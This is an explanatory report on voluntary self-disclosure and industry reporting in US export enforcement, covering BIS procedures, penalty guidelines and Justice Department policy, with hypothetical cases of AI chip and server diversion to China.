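# Voluntary Self-Disclosure and Industry Reporting in US Export Enforcement

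## Why a small export-control agency needs firms to report

Export controls are legal limits on what people and firms may send abroad, to whom, and for what use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS has few investigators for the amount of trade it oversees, so it depends on companies to report violations. A company can report its own violation in a voluntary self-disclosure (VSD) or send in a tip about someone else's. Between 2022 and 2024, BIS changed the terms for both kinds of report.

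Advanced AI chips are a hard test of this arrangement. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, an issue brief from IAPS, a think tank that wants BIS to pay whistleblowers, estimates that smugglers likely moved hundreds of thousands of these chips into China over two years. Moving a controlled item to a buyer, country or use that the rules forbid is called diversion.

### The agency and its rules

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and applies that Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and some products that foreign factories make with American technology. A server can therefore leave California lawfully and still be involved in a violation a year later, when its buyer in a third country ships it to China without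 a licence. Some violations involve no shipment, because an engineer can release controlled technology in an email or a conversation.

The Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) within BIS investigates violations and receives disclosures. Its special agents work on civil cases, which BIS brings itself, and criminal cases, which the Justice Department prosecutes.

As of December 2026, whether a seller needs a licence to export AI chips depends on where the chips are going and who owns the buyer. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to send advanced computing chips, and computers that contain them, to countries in three Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) groups: D:1 (national-security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries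 under a US arms embargo, including China). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have a US headquarters or parent. Wherever the chips are going, a seller also needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates to November 2023. A licence is also required for chips that the seller knows will serve such companies on a large scale from a data centre. For exports to China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The position of the United Arab Emirates is less settled. In a July 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee, the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wrote that a change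 in the country's status had given the Emirati company G42 licence-free access to advanced chips.

### Civil and criminal liability

A firm deciding whether to report itself has to consider two kinds of liability. Civil liability generally needs no proof of intent. An exporter that ships an item without a required licence has broken the rules, even if a clerk misread the product classification. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may then impose a fine, revoke a licence or bar the firm from exporting. However, BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) explains that the 2018 Act lets the agency scale civil penalties to the seriousness of the violation, the violator's culpability, and its record of cooperation in disclosing the violation.

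For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must show that the person acted wilfully, which roughly means that they acted deliberately and knew the conduct was unlawful. An individual who is convicted can go to prison.

A company that discloses an honest mistake concedes most of what BIS needs for a civil case, since lack of intent is generally no defence. It fears a fine, legal bills and an investigation that may uncover more violations. A company whose emails show that a sales manager knew the chips were bound for a forbidden buyer has much more to fear, because its disclosure goes to an office staffed with criminal investigators. Firms are therefore probably less willing to report as the conduct gets worse, which is the opposite of what BIS wants.

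Once a party knows that a violation has occurred in connection with an item, it may not transfer, store or dispose of that item without special permission. So a firm that finds an innocent error and quietly carries on with the same goods can commit a second violation, this time knowingly. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS when it made its policy changes, explained this in a January 2024 speech that WTTL, a trade newsletter, printed in condensed form.

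### The agents and the trade they cover

The latest official count, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (June 2025), is about 150 criminal investigators. The request gives their average caseload as 23 in one place and 26 in another, compared with 6 to 10 for agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. BIS processed 30,500 licence applications in 2025, according to its annual report as cited in Warren's letter. That figure understates the trade BIS has to oversee, because most exports under the EAR need no licence.

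Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to Congress as head of BIS, gave a larger figure of 299 positions for the enforcement unit, but that covers all its staff, not just agents. The agents also aren't all working on exports. In November 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that it had temporarily assigned some of them to additional protective duties, citing security threats, according to International Business Times' *Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security* (2026). The article relays a report in The Atlantic that they were guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

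Peters (2026), Axelrod's successor, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that violators "exploit our limited numbers" by diverting more goods and routing them through more complicated international networks. If he is right, the number of agents affects how many violations occur as well as how many BIS catches.

### How a violation can come to light

More agents would help, but they would still start most cases with someone else's information. There are eight main routes.

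| Route | Who holds the information | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | The firm that broke the rules, in its order files, emails and audits | Anything the firm did not look for, or prefers to keep quiet |
| Tip | Competitors, suppliers, freight forwarders, customers | Proof: an outsider sees a lost sale or an odd order, seldom the documents behind it |
| Whistleblower report | Employees and other insiders | Schemes whose insiders all profit, or fear for their jobs |
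| End-use check | The foreign buyer, who shows a visiting US official the goods | Goods that move on after the visit, and sites no official reaches |
| Shipping and financial data | Customs authorities, carriers, banks | False declarations and payments through front companies |
| Intelligence | US agencies and allied governments | Cases that officials cannot pursue in the open without exposing a source |
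| Outside research | Laboratories that take chips apart, think tanks, data analysts | The route the item took and the names of those who moved it |
| Press | Journalists and the people who talk to them | Records that only a subpoena can reach |

Only end-use checks begin with the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) own staff, and their coverage is limited. BIS reported just over 1,440 checks in 60 countries in one year. That is about one check for every 21 licence applications in 2025, though the comparison is loose because the checks are from an earlier year. Kessler put the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas at 25, though the problem is largely overseas.

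Information the government already has can be of little use if it is hard to find. Banks, for example, file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Until that office and BIS agreed on standard key terms, Axelrod said, banks had no uniform way to mark a report about suspected export evasion, and BIS analysts had to search through all the reports for the relevant ones. There are now two terms, one for evasion involving Russia and one for everywhere else, but a bank has to suspect evasion before it can use either.

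Outsiders have uncovered at least one very large case. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. According to IAPS, this was discovered only when an independent firm took apart a Huawei chip and recognised TSMC's work. Journalists raise vaguer suspicions. Warren's letter quotes Politico on the possibility that a gap in the rules let "an unknown number of high-end semiconductors" reach Beijing. That is a reason to ask questions, but it is not enough evidence for a case against anyone.

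Firms have details about a sale that other sources mostly lack. A seller knows who placed the order, what the buyer said it was for, who approved the sale and which warnings went unanswered. An investigator who starts from a customs record or a dismantled chip has to reconstruct all of that, often in a country where a US subpoena has little force.

### The "force multiplier" claim

Officials argue that help from firms lets a small agency do the work of a larger one. The 2025 budget request describes enforcement as dependent on "especially the help of U.S. industry and academia". Axelrod noted that one federal agency had more agents in Tampa than he had for the whole country, and said BIS was looking for partners to extend its "reach and impact".

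Companies can tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about violations it would otherwise never hear of. As Axelrod put it, "it's impossible for us to punish violations we don't know about". He wanted violators to disclose their own violations and law-abiding firms to report the violators who were taking their sales. When BIS turned its new policies into a regulation, *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) attributed an increase in both kinds of report to them and cited the "important role industry plays in protecting national security".

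The new policies also save time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts disclosures using its penalty guidelines, which list aggravating factors that count toward a higher penalty and mitigating factors that count toward a lower one. A violation is minor or technical if it has no aggravating factors and significant if it has at least one. Under the new policies, OEE resolves minor cases quickly, often with no penalty, so that it can "focus its limited resources on more serious cases", in BIS's words. Axelrod asked companies to shift their own compliance spending toward more serious cases too.

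The second part can work while the first fails, because a faster process for paperwork errors saves agents' time even if no firm ever discloses a serious violation. A rise in total filings would therefore be weak evidence that BIS is learning of the violations it most wants to know about.

Firms may tend to disclose the violations that are easy to admit. An exporter that put the wrong code on a form loses almost nothing by reporting it and gains a record of good behaviour, but one that sold restricted chips through a shell company has strong reasons to stay quiet. Axelrod seemed aware of this when he asked for compliance programmes that find and disclose significant violations, "not just minor or technical ones".

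Even a willing firm cannot disclose what it does not know. In a brief supporting a bill that would reward individual informants, IAPS describes BIS and industry alike as "largely in the dark" about where diversion happens and who is behind it. IAPS therefore has a reason to stress how little companies reveal, but the description does seem to fit chip smuggling. The goods often pass through small resellers in places such as Singapore or Malaysia. The manufacturer may have sold in good faith and lost track of the chips after one or two resales, and the smugglers who know exactly where they went will not report it.

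BIS tries to overcome firms' reluctance to report by making silence count against them. Its policy also partly addresses firms' ignorance of violations. Axelrod warned that a firm could not avoid the choice of whether to disclose by declining to investigate, because OEE also weighs the quality of a company's compliance programme when it sets a penalty. That puts pressure on a company to examine its own records, but does much less to reveal what happens in a reseller's warehouse abroad.

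Two recent developments complicate the case for relying on firms. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement staff already had "more cases and leads than they can handle". If so, another report helps only if it is better than those already waiting. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the Commerce Department has been engaging less with industry while it stresses enforcement. Less engagement fits poorly with a system that depends on what companies choose to report.

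### The policy changes, 2022 to 2024

BIS built the current system through three memoranda and a rule:

- **30 June 2022:** a memo promised tougher penalties for serious violations and created a fast track for minor self-disclosures.
- **18 April 2023:** a memo made a firm's deliberate silence about a significant violation an aggravating factor and promised credit for tips about others.
- **16 January 2024:** a memo let firms bundle minor violations into one short quarterly report and urged them to file by email.
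- **16 September 2024:** a rule wrote these policies into the EAR and changed how OEE calculates the base penalty, the starting amount before it applies aggravating and mitigating factors.

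## How a company discloses its own violation, step by step

A company that reports its own violation follows § 764.5 of the EAR. The September 2024 rule is the latest amendment listed in a January 2025 online copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure*. The agency changed its rules on AI chips in November 2026, but its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does not amend § 764.5 or the penalty guidelines.

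Until the June 2022 memo, BIS used the same procedure for every disclosure, even for minor errors. WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy* dates the 60-day target for minor cases to the same month. Later changes shortened the process for minor violations and addressed goods that had already been exported unlawfully.

| Feature | Earlier practice | Current practice | Source of the change |
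|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks | One process for all disclosures | Separate tracks for minor and significant violations | June 2022 memo |
| Time to resolve minor cases | No separate target | Generally 60 days | June 2022 memo |
| Settlements without a fine | Not a listed option | Available for cases of middling seriousness | June 2022 memo |
| Deliberate silence about a significant violation | The firm lost credit for disclosing | It also counts against the firm | April 2023 memo |
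| Report on a minor violation | Full narrative with documents | Short account, which may cover a whole quarter | January 2024 memo |
| Permission to handle unlawfully exported goods | Only a party that had filed a VSD could ask | Anyone may ask | January 2024 memo |
| Return of such goods to the United States | BIS had to approve | The firm only has to notify OEE | September 2024 rule, going further than the January 2024 memo |

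### Before the first email

A disclosure might begin with an audit, a bank's question or a call to the support desk. The employee who finds the problem cannot make a VSD alone, because under § 764.5 a firm gets credit only if its senior management knew about and authorised the disclosure. An employee who writes to OEE without that approval is reporting the firm rather than disclosing on its behalf.

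The firm also loses the credit if it discloses after OEE or any other federal agency has learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry into it. Both must have happened, so a firm can still qualify if an agency has received a report but not read it. But a firm usually can't know what an agency has read. Waiting is especially risky with AI chips, because journalists, researchers and customs officers are looking for the same shipments.

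A firm that discloses promptly still has no enforceable right to lenient treatment. OEE alone decides how much weight the disclosure gets, and aggravating factors can outweigh it.

The firm then chooses a track, but the definition of a minor violation is not entirely clear. The penalty guidelines list four aggravating factors: wilful or reckless conduct, awareness of the conduct, harm to the aims of the export controls, and deliberate non-disclosure. § 764.5's definition of a minor violation cites only the paragraph on wilful or reckless conduct. *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page for filers, is stricter and asks them to explain why their case does not involve wilfulness, awareness, or harm to the controls.

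If a careless but honest clerk ships a restricted AI chip to a Chinese military laboratory, the firm might be able to use the short track on a literal reading of § 764.5. It could not do so under the guidance, because OEE judges harm partly by how sensitive the item is and who received it. A firm that is unsure should use the track for significant violations, and any firm whose restricted chips have reached a forbidden buyer would be wise to start there.

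### The short track: a paperwork error

BIS gives three examples of minor violations: immaterial errors in export filings, records lost to a flood or a computer virus, and use of the wrong licence exception when another one would have covered the shipment. (A licence exception lets a firm export a controlled item without applying for a licence, on set conditions.)

A hypothetical Ohio company sells a $12,000 oscilloscope to a German university. The sale needs no licence, but a clerk types $21,000 into the Electronic Export Information, the data that exporters file with the government about a shipment. In April the compliance officer checks the previous quarter's filings and finds this error and two similar ones.

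She corrects the filings with the Census Bureau and lists all three shipments in a spreadsheet, giving for each the destination, the parties, and the number, classification and value of the items. In a covering note she explains that the clerk had been copying values by hand, that there are no aggravating factors, and that the company's software now takes the values from the invoice. She emails this to OEE with the word "abbreviated" in the subject line. She does not have to attach the invoices or search five years of records unless the OEE director asks her to.

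OEE should reply within 60 days. It either tells the company that it will take no action or sends a warning letter, in which it describes the apparent violation and urges the company to comply in future. After either reply, OEE can return to the matter if it learns something new.

Section 764.5 limits bundling to violations that occurred within the preceding quarter, while the guidance uses the looser phrase "close in time". A company that discovers a two-year-old error today may therefore need to disclose it in a separate filing.

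If the clerk in the oscilloscope case had entered the wrong classification number and so missed a licence requirement, that one mistake could have produced three violations under the penalty guidelines: an unlicensed export, a false classification, and a false statement that no licence was needed. OEE generally treats such violations as related when it decides on charges. But if it suspects an aggravating factor, the director can demand a full narrative, which the company then has 180 days to supply.

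### The full track: AI servers in the wrong hands

In October 2025, a hypothetical American server maker sells 64 AI servers to a distributor in Malaysia, which says it will run them in its own data centre. The sale needs no licence, because the licence requirement for Malaysia does not begin until November 2026. On 2 March 2026, a support engineer opens a repair request. The serial number matches one of the 64 servers, but the address is in Shenzhen and belongs to a Chinese company that could not lawfully receive the server without a licence.

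The maker may not have broken any rule. If the distributor bought the servers for its own use and resold them later, the violation may be the distributor's alone, and the maker could simply send OEE a tip. If the servers were bound for Shenzhen all along, the maker may have made an unlicensed export to China and named the wrong end user in its filing, even though the distributor deceived it. The maker does not have to settle this before it writes to OEE, because Section 764.5 is open to anyone who believes they *may* have violated the EAR.

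The maker stops shipping to the distributor, preserves its records and gets senior management's approval to disclose. On 6 March it emails OEE an initial notification with the company's name, a contact person, and a brief description of the suspected violations and their extent. OEE confirms in writing the date it received the email.

If some of the servers are still in transit, the maker should telephone instead and confirm in writing afterwards. Section 764.5 provides for oral notice when goods might still be kept from an unauthorised recipient. Speed matters most in this case because agents who hear early may be able to stop the servers. By the time a full report arrives months later, the buyer has probably installed them.

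#### The review and the 180-day deadline

The company now has 180 days, until 2 September, to submit its full narrative. First it has to examine every export transaction in which it suspects a violation. BIS recommends going back five years from the initial notification, in this case to March 2021. A shorter review isn't an offence, but the company gets no credit for a violation it fails to find and disclose, and OEE may find it later.

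Suppose the review shows that the same distributor bought another 16 servers in 2024 and that these also went to Shenzhen. The maker did not mention them in March because it did not know about them. If its narrative is complete and arrives on time, OEE treats the 16 servers as disclosed on 6 March along with the rest. That could preserve the maker's credit if, for example, customs officers had opened their own inquiry into the 2024 shipment in June. This gives firms a reason to write to OEE before they understand the whole problem, which is sensible if the aim is to get information early.

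In the narrative, the firm has to explain what kind of violation occurred, when and how. It gives licence numbers, the quantity, value and classification of the goods, and any mitigating circumstances. It also describes how it carried out its review and what it has done to prevent a repeat. The firm must supply complete identities and addresses for everyone involved, at home and abroad, and this list is probably the most useful part for an investigator of chip diversion. In the example, it would cover the distributor, the freight forwarder and the company in Shenzhen. If two shell companies handled the servers in between, the maker may not know about them and so may leave them out.

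The maker attaches the documents that support its account, such as purchase orders, invoices, air waybills, end-user statements and internal emails, and keeps the others in case OEE asks for them. An authorised official certifies that everything is true to the best of their knowledge. A false statement in the disclosure would be another violation. The maker can request a meeting, though OEE thinks meetings are generally unnecessary.

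Reviews of foreign sales can be slow, especially when a distributor will not hand over its records. The OEE director can extend the deadline if the company shows that it began its review promptly, has moved as fast as it could while being thorough, still needs more time, and has considered interim measures to prevent further violations. The company must also propose a timetable. In return, the director may require the company to agree to pause the statute of limitations, the legal time limit for bringing a case.

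OEE will not consider an extension request that arrives after the deadline. Missing the deadline can reduce or eliminate the credit for disclosing, though it is not itself a violation.

#### What OEE can do with the disclosure

OEE investigates every disclosure that indicates a significant violation. It has no 60-day target on this track and must only move as quickly as the facts permit. The investigation can end in five ways:

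- OEE tells the firm that it will take no action.
- It issues a warning letter.
- It sends a proposed charging letter, in effect a draft of the charges, and tries to settle.
- It issues a formal charging letter if the firm will not settle, and the case goes before an administrative law judge.
- It refers the matter to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution.

A company that faces prosecution may also have to pay BIS a civil penalty. If the company refuses to settle, the formal letter can contain more charges than the draft did, and the penalty can exceed the amount the guidelines would set in a settlement.

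OEE can settle without a fine if the violation deserves more than a warning but was not egregious and did no serious harm to national security. In such a settlement, OEE suspends an order barring the firm from exporting, as long as the firm meets conditions such as staff training. The server maker could plausibly face no action if the distributor had fooled it completely. A settlement without a fine seems less likely if dozens of advanced AI servers are running in Shenzhen, because OEE would first have to conclude that the harm was not serious.

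### Goods that nobody may touch

While OEE investigates, the repair request from Shenzhen is still open, but the maker cannot lawfully do the repair. Section 764.2(e) bans dealing with goods known to be part of a violation, which includes using, repairing and servicing them as well as selling and storing them. Because the maker has filed a disclosure, it would also find it hard to deny knowing about the violation.

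The ban applies even to people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose ten of the 64 servers never left a warehouse in Singapore, whose owner stored them in good faith. Once the maker tells the owner what happened, the owner may not move, sell or even keep storing them without permission. Before 2024, only a party that had submitted a VSD could ask for that permission, so a warehouse owner with no violation to disclose could not.

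Since January 2024, anyone has been able to notify OEE that a violation has occurred and ask for permission to deal with the goods involved. The request goes to the Office of Exporter Services, another part of BIS, with a copy to OEE. It must identify the parties and the items, explain how the violation happened, and specify each activity the applicant wants to carry out. An applicant that believes it has done nothing wrong can choose not to have OEE treat the notice as a self-disclosure.

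BIS also gains information from this. The warehouse owner has a business reason to tell OEE where ten of the servers are and who put them there. Forwarders, repair firms and later buyers who see diverted chips but have no violation to confess could report for the same reason. The company in Shenzhen will not, because it already has its servers and so has no reason to ask.

The Office of Exporter Services judges a request partly by the licensing policy for the item and destination. It would probably refuse to let the maker repair the servers for a buyer that could not have obtained a licence. It seems more likely to let the maker sell the ten stranded servers to a lawful buyer, although that sale may need its own export authorisation. Permission from BIS would make the future dealings it covers lawful under § 764.2(e), but the company would remain liable for the original violation.

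Returning goods to the United States is simpler. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Wants More Self-Disclosures of Export Violations* reported that the January 2024 memo created a presumption that BIS would authorise a return, whoever asked. Under the September 2024 rule, once someone has disclosed the unlawful export, the person returning the item no longer needs authorisation and only has to notify the OEE director. The agency's guidance page still carries the memo's wording about a presumption, but the regulation is binding. After the servers return, § 764.5 requires no further permission to deal with them, provided that the owner follows the ordinary export rules.

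A company that made a simple filing error doesn't need permission to go on dealing with the item. The Ohio company with the mistyped value only has to notify OEE and correct its filing before it does anything more with the oscilloscope.

### Telling the Justice Department

Suppose that in May the server maker's lawyers find an email in which a sales manager told the distributor to keep the Shenzhen company's name off the order. The conduct now looks wilful, and so possibly criminal. The disclosure to BIS does not prevent a prosecution. If OEE refers the case, it tells the Justice Department that the company came forward, but prosecutors decide how much weight to give that.

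On 10 March 2026 the department adopted a single policy for corporate crime, with an exception for antitrust. The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* summarises what a company can expect:

- Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that disclosed the misconduct to an appropriate criminal office of the department, cooperated fully and put matters right in good time, if there are no aggravating circumstances. They may decline even when there are some. The company still gives up its gains and compensates any victims.
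- A company that cooperated and put matters right, but does not qualify for a declination, normally gets a non-prosecution agreement. Prosecutors bring no charges as long as the company keeps to its terms. The agreement lasts less than three years and involves no outside compliance monitor, and the fine is 50% to 75% below the low end of the sentencing range.
- In all other cases prosecutors choose the outcome. A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* puts the largest possible reduction in the fine at 50%.

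Export cases fall to the Justice Department's National Security Division, which used to be less generous. Under its 2024 policy, a company that disclosed a violation, cooperated and fixed the problem could generally expect a non-prosecution agreement without a fine, and the division could choose to decline prosecution altogether. The division reached only four public resolutions in the decade its own policies were in force, according to Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*.

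Fagell and his co-authors, who advise companies on such cases, doubted that the new text alone would change much. Aggravating circumstances include the "nature and seriousness" of the offence, and prosecutors could regard almost any export crime as serious because it touches national security. That worry applies fully to AI chips. It has eased slightly since June 2026, when the division declined to prosecute the German engineering company Bosch over shipments to Huawei, according to Fox Rothschild's *DOJ's Corporate Enforcement Policy Is Tested and Shows Self-Disclosure Works*. A sensitive Chinese customer therefore does not rule out a declination, but this is only one case, and BIS separately fined Bosch $36 million.

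#### When a disclosure counts as voluntary

The Justice Department's timing test differs from BIS's. According to an article in the National Law Review, the company must come forward reasonably soon after it learns of the misconduct, before the department knows about it and before exposure is imminent. A company that discloses because a newspaper is about to print the story can therefore fail this test, but under § 764.5 it could still get credit from BIS if no agency had opened an inquiry.

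If an employee reports misconduct both internally and to the Justice Department, the company can still qualify for a declination by disclosing the misconduct to the department promptly and within 120 days of receiving the internal report. Section 764.5 has no such grace period, so the company may be too late for BIS credit if the employee's report has already led to an inquiry.

The company must also have had no existing duty to report the violation. This requirement could matter more as BIS attaches reporting conditions to chip sales, because prosecutors may give a seller no credit for disclosing what it already had to report.

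According to a second article in the National Law Review, cooperation also requires regular updates as the investigation proceeds, evidence from overseas, a root-cause analysis, discipline for staff, and controls on personal and disappearing messages. The server maker would have to produce the evidence it holds in Malaysia and China as well as in California, probably more quickly than BIS's 180 days would suggest.

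#### Why a filing with BIS may not be enough

Law firms differ on whether a disclosure made only to BIS can earn credit in a criminal case. Baker McKenzie's *DOJ National Security Division Issues Guidance on Voluntary Self-Disclosures* says it cannot. A&O Shearman says disclosures to a regulator generally do not qualify, but one made in good faith may "if appropriate under the circumstances". A&O Shearman's version quotes the policy and is probably more accurate, but a company cannot rely on the exception because prosecutors decide whether it applies.

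If the server maker files only with BIS, OEE may refer the case to prosecutors before the company has told them anything. A later filing with the department might then come too late to count as voluntary. The division's guidance of 30 March 2026 asks companies to report possible national-security crimes to its own disclosure mailbox. A firm that sees signs of wilful conduct at the outset therefore has good reason to write to BIS and the division on the same day. The server maker saw none until May, so it should write to the division as soon as its lawyers understand what the email means.

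A company that made only a paperwork error has no reason to disclose it to prosecutors. The decision is harder when a manager ignored warnings but nobody can yet show what he knew. Going to prosecutors may turn a civil matter into a criminal investigation, but a company that doesn't go may lose the chance of a declination, a decision not to prosecute.

The policy protects companies, not individuals, so the sales manager could go to prison even if his employer is never charged. Senior managers must authorise the disclosure to BIS, and if they also approved the sale, disclosing it could lead to their own imprisonment.

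## How disclosure and silence change the penalty

OEE calculates civil penalties using Supplement No. 1 to Part 766 of the EAR, usually called the penalty guidelines, which BIS revised in September 2024. The guidelines apply to settlements but do not entitle a company to one.

OEE starts with the maximum penalty the law allows. It then sets a base penalty, which depends on how serious the case is and whether the firm disclosed the violation, and adjusts that amount for the facts of the case.

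### The maximum and the four base penalties

Under the 2018 Act, BIS can fine a firm up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. The dollar amount normally rises each year with inflation. It was $364,992 in 2024 and is now $374,474, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the online federal code. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped statisticians from publishing the October 2025 price data that the adjustment requires (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, 2026).

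The fixed dollar amount sets the maximum only for transactions worth up to $187,237. Above that, twice the transaction's value is greater, so the maximum for any sizeable order of AI servers is double the price. Splitting a large order into small shipments doesn't lower the seller's maximum penalty, because the maximum applies to each violation. A single unlicensed shipment worth $10 million carries a maximum of $20 million, while sending the same goods in 100 shipments of $100,000 each brings the total to about $37.4 million.

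To find the base penalty, OEE needs to know whether the firm made a disclosure that meets § 764.5 and whether the case is egregious, which means a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. The OEE director now decides alone whether a case is egregious. Before 2024, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement had to agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets these base amounts:

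| | The firm disclosed | OEE learned some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the full transaction value |
| Egregious | Up to half the statutory maximum | Up to the full statutory maximum |

For a large sale, the ceiling in a case that isn't egregious is half the sale price if the firm discloses the violation and the full price if it doesn't. In an egregious case, these ceilings double. A firm that discloses an egregious violation therefore faces the same ceiling as one that doesn't disclose a lesser violation. The director's view of how serious the case is can affect the penalty as much as the firm's decision whether to disclose.

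All four amounts are ceilings. In an egregious case, the director picks a figure within the range based on the factors that made the case egregious. For other cases, the guidelines don't explain how OEE chooses a starting point below the ceiling.

### Adjusting the base penalty

OEE then moves the penalty up or down. Wilfulness, awareness, harm to the controls and deliberate non-disclosure push it up. Three things push it down:

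- **Remedial response:** the firm stopped the conduct at once, worked out the causes, told senior management and fixed its procedures.
- **Exceptional cooperation:** the firm handed over everything relevant, including records held overseas, or helped OEE with a case against someone else. Agreeing to pause the statute of limitations also helps, while refusing doesn't count against the firm.
- **A licence was likely:** BIS would probably have approved the export if the firm had applied.

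The last of these depends on the AI chip's model and the buyer. A seller might use it for a chip that BIS now reviews case by case for China, if the buyer was an ordinary business, but it would not work for a chip whose license BIS presumes it will deny.

Other facts, such as the firm's size, export experience, compliance programme and record, can raise or lower the penalty. OEE used to consider only the past five years of a firm's penalties and warnings, but BIS removed that limit in 2024. BIS also made clear that OEE can consider any agreement with prosecutors over a criminal violation, including a non-prosecution agreement. If a company discloses a crime to the Justice Department and gets such an agreement, OEE may therefore cite the agreement in a later case.

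No adjustment can take a penalty above the statutory maximum. In a case that isn't egregious, OEE can raise the penalty from the full price of the goods to double that price. If the case is egregious and the firm didn't disclose the violation, the base penalty may already be at the maximum, in which case aggravating factors can't raise it further.

### The scale before September 2024

In 2024, BIS changed the penalty ceilings for non-egregious cases but not for egregious ones. Under the earlier guidelines, the base penalty in a non-egregious case could not exceed $125,000 if the firm had disclosed or $250,000 if it had not, however large the sale. OEE used value brackets to reach those figures. For instance, a $100,000 transaction had a scheduled amount of $170,000, and any transaction worth $170,000 or more reached the $250,000 limit.

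The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) illustrated the problem with the example of a disclosed, non-egregious $100 million transaction. The penalty could not exceed $125,000, or 0.125% of the sale. BIS argued that such amounts neither deterred firms nor gave them a reason to spend properly on compliance.

The base penalty for that disclosed $100 million sale can now be as much as $50 million. If the firm doesn't disclose the sale and OEE finds out, the maximum is $100 million, up from $250,000. Staying silent can therefore add $50 million to the base penalty, when it used to add at most $125,000. But the maximum for a firm that discloses has also risen 400-fold, and disclosure still only halves the base penalty.

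BIS also removed the fixed percentages for certain mitigating factors, such as the reduction of up to 25% for a first violation. BIS said firms had wrongly treated the percentages as entitlements, when aggravating factors could offset them. It also thought no set of percentages could cover every combination of facts.

Firms relied on predictable discounts. Crowell & Moring's *New U.S. Department of Commerce Policy Further Incentivizes Disclosures* (April 2023) described an "automatic 50% reduction of any penalty" for a disclosure. Disclosure still automatically halves the ceiling on the base penalty, but OEE decides everything after that. Lawyers can no longer use a published range to estimate how much a clean record would reduce a client's penalty.

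The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says on its *Penalties* page that the 2024 guidelines brought "greater transparency and predictability". That is partly true, since penalties now follow the value of the sale, but it seems wrong about the reward for disclosing. BIS itself advertised "increased flexibility" in setting penalties when it issued the rule, and the law firm Thompson Hine titled its client alert *BIS Enhances Its Enforcement Discretion*. Giving the Office of Export Enforcement much more discretion over the final penalty makes that penalty harder for a firm to predict.

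### When silence became an aggravating factor

Before April 2023, deliberately not disclosing a violation was neither an aggravating nor a mitigating factor, as Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Policy Memo to Incentivize More Disclosures of Export Violations* (2023) explains. The guidelines included a note that failing to file a voluntary self-disclosure was not concealment.

Axelrod's memo of 18 April 2023 ended the neutral treatment of firms that chose not to file. He wanted those firms to know that they "risk incurring concrete costs". The memo also offered credit for tips about other firms, and Steptoe's *A Carrot and a Stick* takes its title from this pairing of costs and credit.

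The new policy applied to "deliberate nondisclosure" of significant possible violations, as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Non-Disclosure of Export Controls Violation May Now Constitute an “Aggravating” Factor* (2023), but both "deliberate" and "significant" needed explaining.

#### What "deliberate" means

In the memo, Axelrod had in mind violations that a firm's own compliance programme had uncovered. BIS used broader wording when it added the policy to the EAR in September 2024. The rule treats non-disclosure as deliberate if a firm uncovers a significant apparent violation it has committed and then chooses not to file a VSD. How the firm found out no longer seems to matter, so a bank's question or a repair request from a city where the item shouldn't be would count as much as a formal audit.

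A firm that never noticed a violation has not chosen to stay silent about it, but it may still face a higher penalty if its managers had reason to know, because OEE treats that as a form of awareness. Leaving the legal question open does not protect a firm either, because BIS defines an apparent violation as conduct that is an actual *or possible* violation. A memo from the company's lawyers concluding that a sale was "arguably lawful" would therefore not settle the matter.

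#### What "significant" means

The 2023 memo described significant violations as ones that "reflect potential national security harm", but Akin Gump's *New BIS Enforcement Policy Further Encourages Disclosures and Whistleblowers* (2023) pointed out that the memo neither defined the term nor gave examples. In 2024 BIS tied the term to the aggravating factors. This made its meaning clearer but also broader, because a reckless shipment of fairly harmless goods can now be significant.

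The change makes little difference to sellers of AI chips. An unlicensed shipment of restricted chips to a Chinese company would probably be significant under either version, because of the item and the buyer.

#### What silence can now cost

A firm that finds a violation and does not report it loses the lower base penalty, and OEE can then raise the amount because the firm chose not to disclose. OEE can also rate the firm's compliance programme lower because the firm did not report what the programme found. BIS has said it may bring charges over conduct that it might have closed with a warning letter, and no fine, if the firm had disclosed it.

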